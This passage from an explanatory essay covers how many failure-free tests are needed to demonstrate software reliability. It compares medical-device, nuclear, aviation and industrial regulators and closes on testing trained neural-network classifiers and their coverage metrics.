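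The same point settles another disagreement. Daniels and Tudor say that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no assurance that one copy will run for two hours. Ladkin regards a million trials on one copy as practically the same test as one trial on each of a million copies. He is right if every trial starts from the same state. Daniels and Tudor are right about a pump that stays on, because each hour of its operation starts from the state the previous hour left.

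Timing is another reason. Many devices run several tasks at once, and a race condition is a fault whose effect depends on the order in which the tasks act. Suppose the pump stores its rate in tenths of a millilitre per hour, using two bytes of memory. When a nurse raises the rate from 25.5 to 25.6, the stored number goes from 255 to 256, which changes both bytes. The program updates them one after the other, a millionth of a second apart. If the motor's task reads the number between the two updates, it gets one new byte and one old one, which together make 511, and runs the pump at 51.1 ml an hour. If that task checks for a new rate every hundredth of a second and keeps the first one it reads, this will happen about once in 10,000 such changes.

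Here the same input from the nurse can produce different results. Fifty-nine repeats would probably all succeed, but 30,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault, so repetition does add information for faults like this. In the formula for p, each input's chance of failure can now be anything from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1, and p is still the average over the profile. If one rate change in 100 crosses a boundary of this kind, p is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.

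The Therac-25's editing fault, which AECL's engineers could not reproduce at first, also depended on timing. Littlewood notes that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. He takes this as a further reason to treat design faults statistically. Daniels and Tudor cite the contents of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that other programs can alter, as a reason not to. Such conditions support Littlewood's view because they make individual failures harder to predict, but they also make it harder to build a test with the right mix of conditions, which supports Daniels and Tudor.

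People can learn how often a system fails without knowing why. Ladkin recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s, operators of large computers knew from experience that every sixth or every tenth restart would hang, and they suspected the hardware when the proportion changed. Few of them had any training in statistics.

Memory can also make results vary. A program that reads a memory location before storing anything there gets whatever an earlier task left behind, so the same calculation may succeed one day and fail the next. This is a software fault, although the leftover value may look random. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which programmers did this on purpose, letting part of Linux's working memory keep its leftover contents at start-up to help generate random numbers. According to one story, somebody tidied it up and the random numbers stopped working properly. A stored value can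 also change because of electrical interference or a failing chip, which is a random hardware failure, since the program itself is correct. Running the same calculation on 59 pumps is therefore also a small test of the pumps' memories.

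## How many tests a low failure rate would need

The stronger objection is that even if deterministic software has a failure probability, no maker could run enough tests to show that it is low enough. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how low the probability has to be.

The success-run formula gives the size of the task. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a program fails in no more than one use in 1,000, the maker needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995, randomly drawn uses without a failure. A claim ten times stronger takes about ten times as many:

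| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 35 days |

The same rule works for software that runs continuously, with hours in place of uses. In Ladkin and Littlewood's table, a rate of one failure in 10^x hours requires 3 × 10^x failure-free hours for 95 percent confidence and 4.6 × 10^x for 99 percent. For one failure per billion hours, 95 percent confidence requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine, and 99 percent requires about 525,000 years.

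As with pumps, a program has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. For a 90 percent chance of passing all 29,956 tests, its true failure probability would have to be about 1 in 284,000.

### What rate a device needs

IEC 62304 and the FDA's software guidance set no failure rate for makers to meet, but IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, does. Its strictest targets are one failure in 10,000 demands for functions that act on demand, and one in 100 million hours for functions that run all the time. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard gives each safety function a reliability target without requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. The standard recommends development methods for the software instead.

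A maker can work out a rate by running the earlier risk formula, p × m × h, backwards from an acceptable chance of harm to p, the software's failure probability. Suppose the maker will accept one injury in a million dose calculations, and one overdose in ten causes an injury. The number of tests then depends on what stands behind the calculator:

| Safeguard | Highest acceptable p | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence |
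|---|---|---|
| Hardware limiter that misses 1 error in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Nurse who overlooks 1 error in 5 | 1 in 20,000 | 59,914 |
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The limiter cannot catch a tenfold overdose in a newborn. Unless a nurse checks the infusion rate, the maker needs to run the number of tests in the last row of the table for that error.

Life-supporting devices that run continuously need much lower failure rates. Suppose hospitals run 10,000 ventilators for 5,000 hours each per year, a total of 50 million hours. If the software stops a patient's breathing support once in 10 million hours, it will do so about five times a year. To demonstrate even that rate, the maker needs 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine.

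### The case against extreme targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) contains the best-known version of this argument. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA and had systems such as digital flight controls in mind. Their main example is a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures.

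A program that fails once in 10 billion hours, on average, would have to run for about 1.14 million years before testers could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years. These figures assume that testers treat the program as a black box, that every input has the same chance of causing a failure, and that tests run at the speed of real use. A single failure is weak evidence about a rate, so a proper test would take longer.

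Butler and Finelli then considered two shortcuts. The first, a reliability growth model, uses the failures seen so far to predict how reliable a program will be after programmers correct the latest fault. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed one fault, and on 0.08 percent after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years.

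The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate and calculate the combined rate. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody could confirm independence at extremely low failure rates without running the test that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

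Butler and Finelli's calculation applies to particular failure-rate targets. They call anything below one failure in 10 million hours "ultrareliability", and rates between that and one in 1,000 hours moderate. They conclude that engineers must either accept a low or moderate reliability requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. The paper therefore does not support the claim that nobody can measure software reliability at all.

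### What an assessor believes before the test

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, but they also considered evidence from outside the test. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how likely each possible failure probability seems before testing. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results to get a posterior. Unlike a success-run test, this method gives a probability that the program is good enough, though that probability depends on the prior.

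The simplest prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k successes and no failures, the chance that the next m uses will all succeed is then

(k + 1) / (k + 1 + m).

After 4,602 successes, the chance that every further use succeeds is 99 percent for the next 46 uses, 82 percent for the next 1,000, and 50 percent for the next 4,603. In a mailing list message, *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) quotes the engineer Martyn Thomas giving Littlewood's rule of thumb that after n hours without a failure, there is about a 50 percent chance of one in the next n hours.

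Littlewood and Strigini derived this rule for an assessor who knows almost nothing about the program beforehand. After a year without failures, that assessor can be only 50% confident of another. To be confident about the next 100,000 years, an assessor must have had nearly all of that confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini examined whether a good development process, mathematical proof or several versions of the program could justify such confidence, and concluded that none could at the most extreme levels of reliability.

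For modest targets, prior evidence can substantially reduce the number of tests needed. The flat prior gives even odds that the program fails more than half the time, which is a strange belief for a maker with a full set of design reviews and test records. But those records don't determine a whole prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

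In an example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor is 75 percent sure that a program fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim no more than one in 10,000. In the worst case, the 75 percent sits at exactly 1 in 100,000. The other 25 percent sits just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable program has the best chance of passing the test. The odds that the program is acceptable start at 3 to 1, and after n failure-free tests they are

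3 × (0.99999 / 0.9999)^n.

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent, after about 20,500 tests, compared with 29,956 under the success-run formula. How many tests this saves depends on the assessor's starting confidence. Below about 56 percent, the method requires more tests than the success-run formula, and an assessor who was only 10 percent sure would need about 57,100.

An assessor who leaves most of the prior unstated may also need many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the flat prior with an assessor who keeps only the probabilities it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and a second boundary, and above that boundary. For claims that take 4,602 failure-free tests with the flat prior, this assessor needs between about 39,000 and 52,000. Most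 of the apparent strength of the 4,602 tests therefore came from the exact shape of the flat prior, which nobody had evidence for.

Whether a maker can use a prior therefore depends on how it justifies the 75 percent. Following IEC 62304 is relevant evidence, but the recall figures cannot show how often software developed that way meets a target of 1 in 100,000. Without such data, the 75 percent is an expert's judgement. It would be easier to defend if the maker had a series of similar products with known failure records.

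### Many faults, each very rare

Lowering the failure probability by finding and correcting faults gets harder as software improves, and Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software shows why. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports that Adams found about 2 percent of the faults caused most of the failures users saw, while a third of the faults practically never caused failures.

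Testers soon find the few faults that often cause failures. Suppose a program has 1,000 small faults left, each of which affects a different one in 10 million uses. Together they make the program fail once in 10,000 uses. A run of 29,956 random tests has a 95 percent chance of triggering at least one of them, but correcting that fault lowers the failure probability by only a thousandth of its value. Any particular fault has a 0.3 percent chance of turning up in that run. A reviewer inspecting the code can find a fault without waiting for the inputs that trigger it. However, Hatton points out that inspection also uses up effort on faults that would never have caused a failure.

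Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, turned the same pattern into a bound. Suppose programmers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault with failure rate λ then survives a period of use t with probability e^(−λt), so on average it contributes λe^(−λt) to the program's failure rate afterwards. A fault with a high rate has probably gone by then, and one with a low rate adds little. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, and N faults can therefore contribute no more than

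N / (e × t),

where e is about 2.718. If the dose calculator starts with five faults, then after 100,000 uses its expected failure probability is at most 5 / 271,828, or about 1 in 54,000.

A life cycle process that leaves half as many faults halves this bound. Bishop and Bloomfield found that data from experiments and telephone exchanges broadly agreed with the theory, and they expect the bound to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic systems. But the bound limits an average and has no confidence level. Calculating it also requires knowing N. In their field examples, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed N was about one and a half times the number of faults already found, but a maker doesn't have that count before release.

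### Wrong inputs, unnoticed failures and corrections

All these calculations assume that the test inputs match real use. Suppose the maker's operational profile omits a situation that occurs in one calculation in 5,000, and the calculator always fails in it. Even 30 million tests without a failure would not reveal this, and a claim that the calculator fails at most once in 10,000 calculations would be false. A claim of 1 in 1,000 could still be true. To support that claim while allowing for unforeseen situations in one use in 5,000, the maker has to show a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,250 on the rest, which takes 3,744 tests instead of 2,995.

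A maker can plausibly observe enough real calculations to know that its profile covers all but one in 5,000. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the maker would have to account for conditions that occur once in 100,000 years of operation, and a faster computer does not help with this.

A person or program, called a test oracle, must also judge whether each output is correct. A pharmacist who takes a minute to check a calculation would need 50 hours for 2,995 tests and about 500 hours for 29,956. A second program can check them in seconds. If it misses half of all wrong answers at random, the maker can compensate by doubling the number of tests. But if both programs drop the decimals from a newborn's weight, they will agree on the wrong dose every time. Knight and Leveson's result with 27 versions gives reason to expect some shared mistakes. Other functions have no formula for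 checking their outputs, but a checker for the dose calculator can work backwards. It multiplies the pumping rate by the drug's concentration, divides by the exact weight, and compares the result with the prescription.

Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor suspects that tests are not independent, a longer run without failures can eventually lower confidence in the software. They mention inputs that are too easy and oracles that miss failures as possible reasons.

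In a simplified example, an assessor is 99 percent sure that the checker works and the calculator fails once in 100,000 uses. The remaining 1 percent covers the possibility that the calculator is bad and the checker approves everything. A good calculator should fail about five times in 500,000 tests, so a clean record over that many tests suggests that the checker is missing failures. The assessor's confidence in the calculator 
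drops to about 97 percent after 100,000 clean tests and to 40 percent after 500,000. Giving the checker some deliberately wrong answers would show much sooner whether it works. The effect disappears if the assessor has good reason to think that the calculator may contain no faults, because a perfect calculator would produce a clean record however long the test ran.

When a test finds a failure and programmers correct the fault, assessors usually restart the count from zero. Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the correction made no difference. Salako and Muhammad give figures for a claim that needs 4,602 failure-free tests with the flat prior. If the program fails on the 100th test, restarting means 4,702 tests in all, while the cautious rule requires 9,229. With their conservative priors, the total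 rises to between about 52,000 and 63,000. If the assessor's starting beliefs are too vague, no number of successes after a single failure will be enough.

There is some reason for this caution. Hatton cites evidence that one correction in seven is itself faulty, and the failure suggests that the developers' earlier checks missed other faults too. But assuming that a correction never works is very pessimistic when the fault is a single line that anyone can inspect. For a maker that updates its software every month, the more serious problem is repeating the test for each version, which it can do if the test runs overnight but not if it takes a year.

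### What cheap tests can settle

Automation makes the number of tests much less of an obstacle when the target is modest. At a tenth of a second per test, a computer can run 46,050 dose calculations in 77 minutes. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day could meet their one-in-a-billion target after 1.32 years of testing at that speed, and one that receives an input a month could meet it after 16 days. They warned that these slow systems often take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer may take longer than producing it. Their main conclusion excludes slow systems, such as dose calculators, because engineers do not usually call them real-time systems.

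Thomas writes that the difficulties "rapidly escalate" at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or better with more than 90 percent confidence. For a dose calculator, the growing difficulty is in defending the profile and the oracle, since the test takes less than a day of computing time. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, takes a similar middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a manufacturer that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

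Modern computers could run even 3 billion hours of tests if the software can run in simulation. With 10,000 processors, each running 100 times faster than real time, the tests would take 125 days. But the result would apply to simulated patients, and the simulation would have to reproduce conditions that a real device meets once in a billion hours.

Medical functions therefore differ in how far testing can go:

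| Function | One trial | How far testing can go |
|---|---|---|
| Dose calculator | One calculation | 1 in 100,000 in a few days, with a formula to check each answer |
| Occlusion alarm | One blockage | 1 in 1,000 in about two days on one test bench, and 1 in 10,000 in three weeks, at a minute per blockage |
| Decision to shock in an automatic defibrillator | One recording of a heart rhythm | Limited by the supply of recordings whose correct reading experts agree on |
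| Automated insulin delivery | Days of wear | Modest rates only, because a simulated patient must respond realistically to every dose |
| Breathing control in a ventilator | One hour of running | One failure in 10 million hours is out of reach in real time |

A maker can sometimes change the device so that a function needs less testing. Suppose the ventilator has a separate alarm that misses one loss of breathing support in 1,000, and staff always respond in time. The control software could then fail once in 10,000 hours, instead of once in 10 million, without leaving more patients unsupported. The maker would need about 30,000 failure-free hours to show that the software meets this lower requirement, which 100 ventilators connected to artificial lungs could complete in less than two weeks.

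## Regulators in other industries that accept or refuse statistical testing

Some regulators accept measurements of how often software fails, so such measurements must be possible. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for a British advisory committee on nuclear safety, found that a safety argument acceptable in one industry might not be acceptable in another, even within the UK. It said the reasons should be investigated.

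### How the UK nuclear regulator uses random tests

A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and shuts down (or "trips") the reactor when they become dangerous. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the software in these systems. Its inspectors use ONR's guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which sets out two kinds of evidence they should expect.

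The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two kinds of evidence for safety software. One is "production excellence", which covers much the same things as IEC 62304: standards, quality management, reviews, and tests of every function. The other is independent confidence building, in which people outside the supplier examine the finished software, preferably with different methods. ONR highly recommends statistical testing to demonstrate numerical reliability. Manufacturers may do this testing themselves but generally don't, so the independent assessors usually do it.

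ONR still wants the case for the software to depend mainly on deterministic methods, such as code analysis, with numerical evidence from random tests in support. In a common position that ONR publishes, nuclear regulators say that a safety assessment cannot be limited to testing the end product, which is close to what the FDA said in 2002. Plant operators also have some freedom to choose their evidence. In slides for the operator EDF Energy, Kuball (2024) lists possible measures that include black-box testing, static code analysis, the supplier's pedigree and prior use.

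The UK approach differs most from the medical one in letting operators use evidence to lower the assumed failure probability. Unless the operator justifies a lower figure, ONR limits the claim for a computer-based system to about 3 failures in 10 demands, which is nearly as pessimistic as assuming that the software always fails. An operator with enough evidence of both kinds can claim as little as 1 in 10,000, which ONR considers the lowest justifiable figure for a single computer-based safety system. The FDA's 2005 guidance gave device makers no way to lower the assumed probability below 1.

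Independent testing also checks the development process. If it reveals many faults, ONR expects the code to be corrected and the operator to re-examine how the supplier produced the software, look for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks. An auditor who only reads signed records has no comparable way to discover that a process is weak.

### Sizewell B and later UK reactors

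Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one made of simple hardware. The target was 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. If both systems meet their targets and fail independently, they will both fail on only 1 demand in 10 million. The argument for multiplying the two figures relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. According to ONR, it remains an open question how to show that two complex computer systems fail independently.

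*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the arrangements for testing this system. Engineers connected a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates to a representative set of the protection equipment. According to Littlewood and colleagues, they ran 5,000 simulated demands, which took about five minutes each on average. That comes to about 17 days of continuous running. A test counted as a failure if the system did not trip the reactor or did not keep it safe afterwards. Needless trips came under a separate requirement.

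If all 5,000 demands pass, they support the target of 1 in 1,000 with slightly more than 99 percent confidence. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would have required about 46,000 demands, or 160 days. The regulator still did not treat such figures as decisive. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues wrote that no test-based demonstration of reliability was yet "sufficiently proven to be definitive", so the argument relied mostly on qualitative evidence.

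UK operators have continued to use the method. At Dungeness B, engineers ran statistical tests on a replacement data processing and control system, to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 demands for its more critical parts. The nuclear industry also paid for research on the method between 2001 and 2017, according to the University of Bristol. The university's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes random tests that also meet coverage criteria, and a way to run the software on simulated hardware. Simulation could allow a very large number of tests at once and shorten a campaign like the one at Sizewell B.

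A 2011 revision of the safety report for the EPR, the reactor design being built at Hinkley Point C, added a section on statistical testing (EDF Energy, 2012). ONR listed these tests and static analysis among the independent checks. The statistical tests can begin only after the factory acceptance tests, because ONR wants independent checks to use the final version of the software. In March 2024, ONR inspected the work in Erlangen, Germany, while functional tests were in progress on an earlier version than the one intended for the site (ONR, 2024), so the statistical tests must still have been some way off.

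ONR still expects high confidence from such tests, typically 99 percent. It may accept 50 percent when an operator needs only a best estimate for a model of the whole plant's risk. At that level, a claim of 1 in 10,000 requires about 7,000 tests.

### A trial in the United States

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, licenses digital systems on deterministic engineering criteria. Two nuclear regulators therefore treat the same kind of software differently, which is good evidence that the nature of software does not determine whether a regulator accepts statistical testing.

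The NRC has nevertheless paid for research on statistical testing. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) tried the method on a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system serves one of the reactor's experimental cooling loops and is meant to shut down the reactor if conditions in the loop become abnormal. Its reliability goal was 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

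The researchers generated inputs from an existing risk model of the reactor, which lists combinations of component failures that could create a demand, with their frequencies. They drew 10,000 samples from the 200 most frequent combinations, in proportion to frequency. They then chose the details of each failure at random, such as how long a valve took to close, which could be anywhere from 15 to 45 seconds. A physics simulation calculated how pressure, temperature and flow would change, and a computer sent the results to the real control system as electrical signals, updated every tenth of a second.

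The correct response was to trip, but judging the outputs was difficult because the researchers had to decide when the trip should occur. In the first run they counted 27 late trips, 964 early ones, and one apparent failure to trip. They reran the failed test 100 times and the system tripped every time, so they attributed the failure to the test equipment. They then removed the artificial noise they had added to the signals, calibrated the equipment more carefully, and repeated all 10,000 tests. This time 45 trips were late and 16 were early. After they corrected for small errors in the input and output modules, no late trips and four early ones remained.

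Chu and colleagues therefore counted no software failures in 10,000 tests. With a flat prior, that gives an average failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, and a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 in 10,000. Only the average meets the system's goal, and ONR would want more than 40,000 tests for the same claim. The result also depends heavily on how the researchers classified the late trips. If all 45 had counted as software failures, the average would have been about 1 in 217. There was reason not to count them, because the half-second limit was stricter than the system's design requirement, which allowed at least 0.78 seconds.

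A more serious weakness is in the operational profile. The 200 combinations account for about 99 percent of demands. If the software always failed in the other 1 percent, its true failure probability would be about 1 in 100, even if it passed every test. The three most frequent combinations also make up about 86 percent of demands, and the simulation treated all three as the same type of failure, so one mistake in modelling that type could affect most of the tests. The researchers chose 200 combinations for a demonstration and say that a fuller study could use more.

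### Civil aviation and general industry

RTCA, a US standards body, publishes DO-178C, the main document that aviation authorities accept for airborne software. It grades software by how severe a failure would be, much as IEC 62304 does, and sets more objectives for the higher levels. Meeting a level's objectives does not establish the software's failure rate. RTCA offers no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, such as the rate at which testers find defects, because it lacked confidence in the available methods.

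Aviation regulators have good reason to be cautious about statistical testing for the most critical software. They expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate well below the lowest that Butler and Finelli thought testing could measure. Littlewood and colleagues note that aircraft software has run for years on hundreds of aircraft without failing, but that record did not exist when regulators had to decide whether to approve the software.

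This reason does not apply to every severity level. For failures that US and European authorities class as "major", the usual limit is one failure per 100,000 flight hours. A maker could demonstrate that with about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 test rigs could complete in about four months. The industry could ask for random tests at that level, but it relies on process objectives instead.

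Aircraft makers have other protections. Littlewood and colleagues report that, for the 777, Boeing used different versions of components whose manufacture it could not observe and compared their outputs by voting. RTCA also lets makers use a product's service history as evidence.

IEC 61508 grades software by target failure rate and relies mainly on development methods for each grade, but Annex D of part 7 describes how to estimate reliability from past use. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the annex covers only software that already exists, although the mathematics is the same for new software. Existing software may have no suitable development records, so its operating history may be the best evidence available. Ladkin and Littlewood know of process control software that is widely used in Europe but was not developed to the standard.

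Ladkin and Littlewood also consider the annex too thin, and sometimes misleading. In one example, a company has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at the second-highest grade. The claim fails because the company cannot show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones. The number of hours would be enough for the least strict rate in that grade's range, which requires 46 million at 99 percent confidence, but not for the strictest, which requires 460 million. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated the required software reliability to assessors' satisfaction, though they think it should be routine.

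| Industry | Document and status | Role of statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | FDA software validation guidance, 2002, still in force for device software | An addition to other tests, with no target |
| Nuclear, UK | Inspectors' guide, Issue 7, December 2023, due for review in December 2026 | Highly recommended in support of claims down to 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear, US | Research report, May 2017, which does not set licensing policy | A trial, while licensing stays deterministic |
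| Civil aviation | DO-178C, 2011, successor to DO-178B | No guidance on reliability models, but service history can count |
| General industry | IEC 61508, second edition, 2010, with work on a third under way | Optional, for past use of existing software |

### Would the nuclear method work for medical devices?

Reactor protection suits random testing partly because demands are rare. If one comes each year, a system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 will fail about once in 1,000 years, and a hardware system may back it up. In a hospital that does 100,000 dose calculations a year, a calculator with the same failure probability would give about 100 wrong doses a year.

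Reactor engineers also know a great deal about the demands, because a plant's safety analysis already lists the faults that could cause them. The correct response is usually to trip, and a needless trip is much less dangerous than a missed one. Finally, the software has to stay the same long enough to justify a test that takes weeks or months. Few medical functions have all these advantages:

| Condition | Infusion pump | Pacemaker | Diagnostic program |
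|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, well-defined demands | Blockages are fairly rare, but dose calculations are frequent | No, it makes a decision at every heartbeat | Frequent, but each case is separate |
| Simple correct response | Yes for a dose or an alarm, less so for controlling flow | Fairly simple, but it depends on the patient's settings | Often disputed, even among experts |
| Modest target | Yes, if a limiter or a nurse catches most errors | Not for patients who depend on it | Often, if doctors also make mistakes |
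| Stable program | Depends on how often the maker updates it | Usually | Depends on how often the maker updates it |

Of the pump's software, the dose calculator is the most like the reactor software to test. Each calculation can start from the same state, hospital records can supply the operational profile, and testers can check the answer against a formula. The calculator is used far more often, but each test takes a fraction of a second instead of five minutes, so the maker can run the extra tests that a stricter target requires. The software that controls the pump's flow is harder to test. A reactor is usually safer after it shuts down, but a pump that stops can kill a patient who depends on the drug, so testers would have to treat both needless stops and missed stops as dangerous.

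A pacemaker senses the heart's beats and sends a small electrical pulse when a beat does not come in time. At 70 beats a minute, it makes about 100,000 decisions a day, and each can depend on earlier beats. ONR limits statistical testing to systems that act on demand, which would exclude a pacemaker. A maker could still measure failures per hour, as for a ventilator. If the target is the same one failure in 10 million hours, and the software can run 1,000 times faster than a real heart, 100 computers could complete the 30 million failure-free hours in under two weeks. It would be difficult to supply realistic heart signals, including interference and rare rhythms, in combination with the many settings that doctors choose.

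For a diagnostic program, the number of tests may be a smaller problem than finding enough cases and establishing the correct diagnoses. Suppose doctors miss 5 percent of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A program that missed no more than 1 percent would be an improvement, and testing it on 299 X-rays of collapsed lungs without a miss would demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence. If one X-ray in 50 shows a collapsed lung, the maker would need about 15,000 randomly chosen X-rays to find that many. Someone must also establish which patients really had the condition, perhaps from later scans, because a panel of doctors might miss the same cases as the program.

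Many such programs are now neural networks, which learn from examples. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because the networks can behave unpredictably and make recommendations that people cannot readily validate.

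## What life cycle evidence shows about a trained model

One example is a program that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. It relies on a neural network, a long calculation that turns the brightness of every pixel into a score between 0 and 1. The calculation depends on numbers called parameters, which were set by training rather than by hand. The developers collected thousands of scans that radiologists had labelled, and a training program adjusted the parameters in small steps until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible. ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, has about 12 million parameters. In this example, the maker then locks the model, so its parameters never change in use.

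This model's failures are systematic in the regulators' sense. It does not wear out, and if it misses a bleed on a scan today, it will miss it on the same scan tomorrow. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental AI, calls this "deterministic repeatability" and warns that it doesn't show a model would give the same answer on a second X-ray of the same tooth. None of the studies in the review had tested that.

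The FDA's 2005 reasoning therefore implies that the maker should rely on the life cycle process. But most of the tools in that process depend on a person having written down what the software should do, first as a requirement and then as code.

### Requirements and traceability

A tester could check the pump's alarm requirement with a clamp and a timer, but nobody can write a comparable requirement for bleeding in terms of pixels. Fresh blood is usually brighter than brain tissue on a CT scan, but so are bone and calcium deposits, and a thin bleed against the skull may be hard to see. Radiologists recognise bleeding from its shape, position and surroundings, but they cannot state an exact rule. If they could, the maker could program that rule instead of training a network.

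The labelled scans take the place of the requirement. They give the right answer for each example, but training determines how the model treats everything else, so it can learn a rule that nobody wanted. *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings* (2018), an early study that tested its algorithms on 21,095 head scans, reports an error that no reviewer could have found in a specification. The algorithms occasionally mistook infarcts (tissue damaged by a blocked artery) and prominent fluid spaces for bleeding.

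A maker can still set performance requirements, such as a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that the model flags 90 percent of the scans that show bleeding. It has to choose these figures carefully. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* describes a bleeding detector built into a CT scanner. On 435 head scans, the detector was right 90.2 percent of the time, and it got at least 90 percent right both among scans with bleeding and among scans without. But few of the patients had bleeding, so only 56.7 percent of the scans it flagged showed any. A maker that required only 90 percent accuracy would still have accepted this detector. A performance requirement also describes a rate in a population of patients, so the maker can check it only by testing a sample of scans.

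Traceability is lost at the same point. A reviewer of the pump could trace a line of code to the requirement it served, but no parameter in the classifier serves a particular requirement, because training adjusts all 12 million together to reduce the error over all the training scans. The maker can trace the hazard of a missed bleed to a performance requirement, a set of test scans and a result. It can also trace each version of the model to the data that produced it. But the classifier's architecture and detailed design contain nothing about bleeding, so they don't link that requirement to the parameters the way the pump's design linked requirements to code.

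### Coverage when there are hardly any branches

A network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, with very few branches, so a handful of tests will run almost all of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten randomly picked inputs ran all of the code in every network it tested. Ten head scans could likewise meet a statement coverage target and leave the tester with almost no idea which bleeds the model misses.

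The DeepXplore researchers proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one step in the network, which combines numbers from the layer before it into a single output. It counts as covered once some test has pushed its output above a threshold. The ten inputs that ran all the code never covered more than 34 percent of the neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares the measure to statement coverage, and researchers have since devised many others, including the combination measure that *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes. Several have a rough counterpart in ordinary testing:

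| Measure | What it counts | Rough counterpart for ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons that some test has switched on | Statement coverage |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's output range that the tests have reached | One test per equivalence class |
| Combination coverage | Combinations of neurons within a layer | Testing every pair of settings |
| Neuron path coverage | Routes through the layers that the tests have followed | Path coverage |

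High coverage has not proved a good sign that tests will find defects. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier experiment and confirmed that tests designed to raise coverage found defects less effectively than gradient-based tests, which calculate the pixel changes that would push the model's answer most strongly towards a mistake. The coverage tests still had some value, because retraining the networks on gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage tests had found.

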